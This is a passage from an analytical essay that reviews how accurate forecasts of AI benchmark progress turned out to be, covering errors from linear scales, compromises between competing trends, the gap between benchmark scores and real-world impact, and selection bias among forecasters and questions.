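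By October 2026 the gap had narrowed. Todd cites an estimate that progress was at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### What the errors had in common

One mistake Todd identifies is treating gains in scores as linear. When scores are low, progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to about 20%, but a linear forecast would predict only 12%. This is the S-curve problem, and converting scores to logits largely avoids it.

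The choice of scale doesn't explain every miss, because a forecaster can use a suitable scale and still misjudge how fast scores will rise. Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in successive years, a fairly steady gain of 0.5 to 0.9 logits a year. They had the shape of the curve about right but missed by 38 points, because the actual gain in the first ten months was 2.6 logits.

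Forecasting a return to the older trend was a more common mistake. In early 2025, forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the two trends, and Cotra adjusted the older one only slightly upward. A compromise is reasonable when both trends seem equally likely, but it is almost certain to be wrong because progress will follow one or the other. A forecaster in this position would do better to publish both numbers with a probability for each, so that readers can drop one as soon as the evidence allows.

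Many forecasters also assumed that AI would take a long time to go from solving a benchmark to achieving something new. Todd expected models to need much longer to get from solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, to producing original insights. But in mathematics, AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, within a year of scoring 40% on FrontierMath.

Mathematics may be an unusually favorable case, because a proof is complete in itself and others can check it. In other fields, the gap between benchmark scores and real-world results has lasted. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd considers that forecast correct. Cotra attributes the lack of AI-planned weddings to weaknesses in reliability and judgment, which exams barely test. Forecasters have to estimate the gap separately for each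 field, and they have only a few fields to learn from.

### Whether broad measures were easier to forecast

Points on different tests aren't comparable, but forecast errors can be compared when they are measured in time. Hypermind forecast a MATH score for 2025 that AI nearly reached three years early, and Todd forecast a FrontierMath score for 2030 that AI came close to more than three years early. In November 2026, the highest score on Epoch's capability index was about five months ahead of the trend line. Ho and colleagues also found only a small error when they tested the index against the arrival of reasoning models.

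The comparison favors broad measures, but it isn't fair. The index forecast extended the trend line only five months beyond its data, while the FrontierMath forecast was for more than a year ahead. The cleanest comparison, between MMLU and MATH, favored the broad test in one year and the narrow one in the next. The best narrow forecasts, those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath in 2025, were as accurate as any broad one. The AI Digest didn't ask about a broad index, so the largest good set of benchmark forecasts can't be used to compare broad and narrow measures.

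The number of independent cases is also smaller than the number of questions. Nearly all the forecasts made since late 2024 cover the same two years and a handful of companies, so one unexpectedly fast period could make them all too low. If progress had returned to its older pace in 2025, many of the same people, using the same methods, would have been too optimistic.

The forecasting record depends partly on which benchmarks and questions organizers choose. They choose tests that current models fail and that companies are likely to work on, which favors fast improvement. In Steinhardt's contest, progress fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which measured resistance to misleading images. Most questions are also about the best score by any system, so a single strong result from any company settles them.

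The choice of forecasters matters just as much. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the individual public predictions it examined about 2025 had overestimated progress. It notes that people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make notable predictions. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Surveys reach more cautious people, but they also have a selection problem. By its first report, LEAP had recruited about 280 experts from a list of roughly 4,000, although adjusting for who responded didn't change its main conclusions.

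The accuracy of past benchmark forecasts does not yet show whose longer-term forecasts to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect transformative AI to take decades, if they think the scores are a poor guide to when it will arrive. Correctly forecasting next year's scores therefore can't settle disagreements about that timing.
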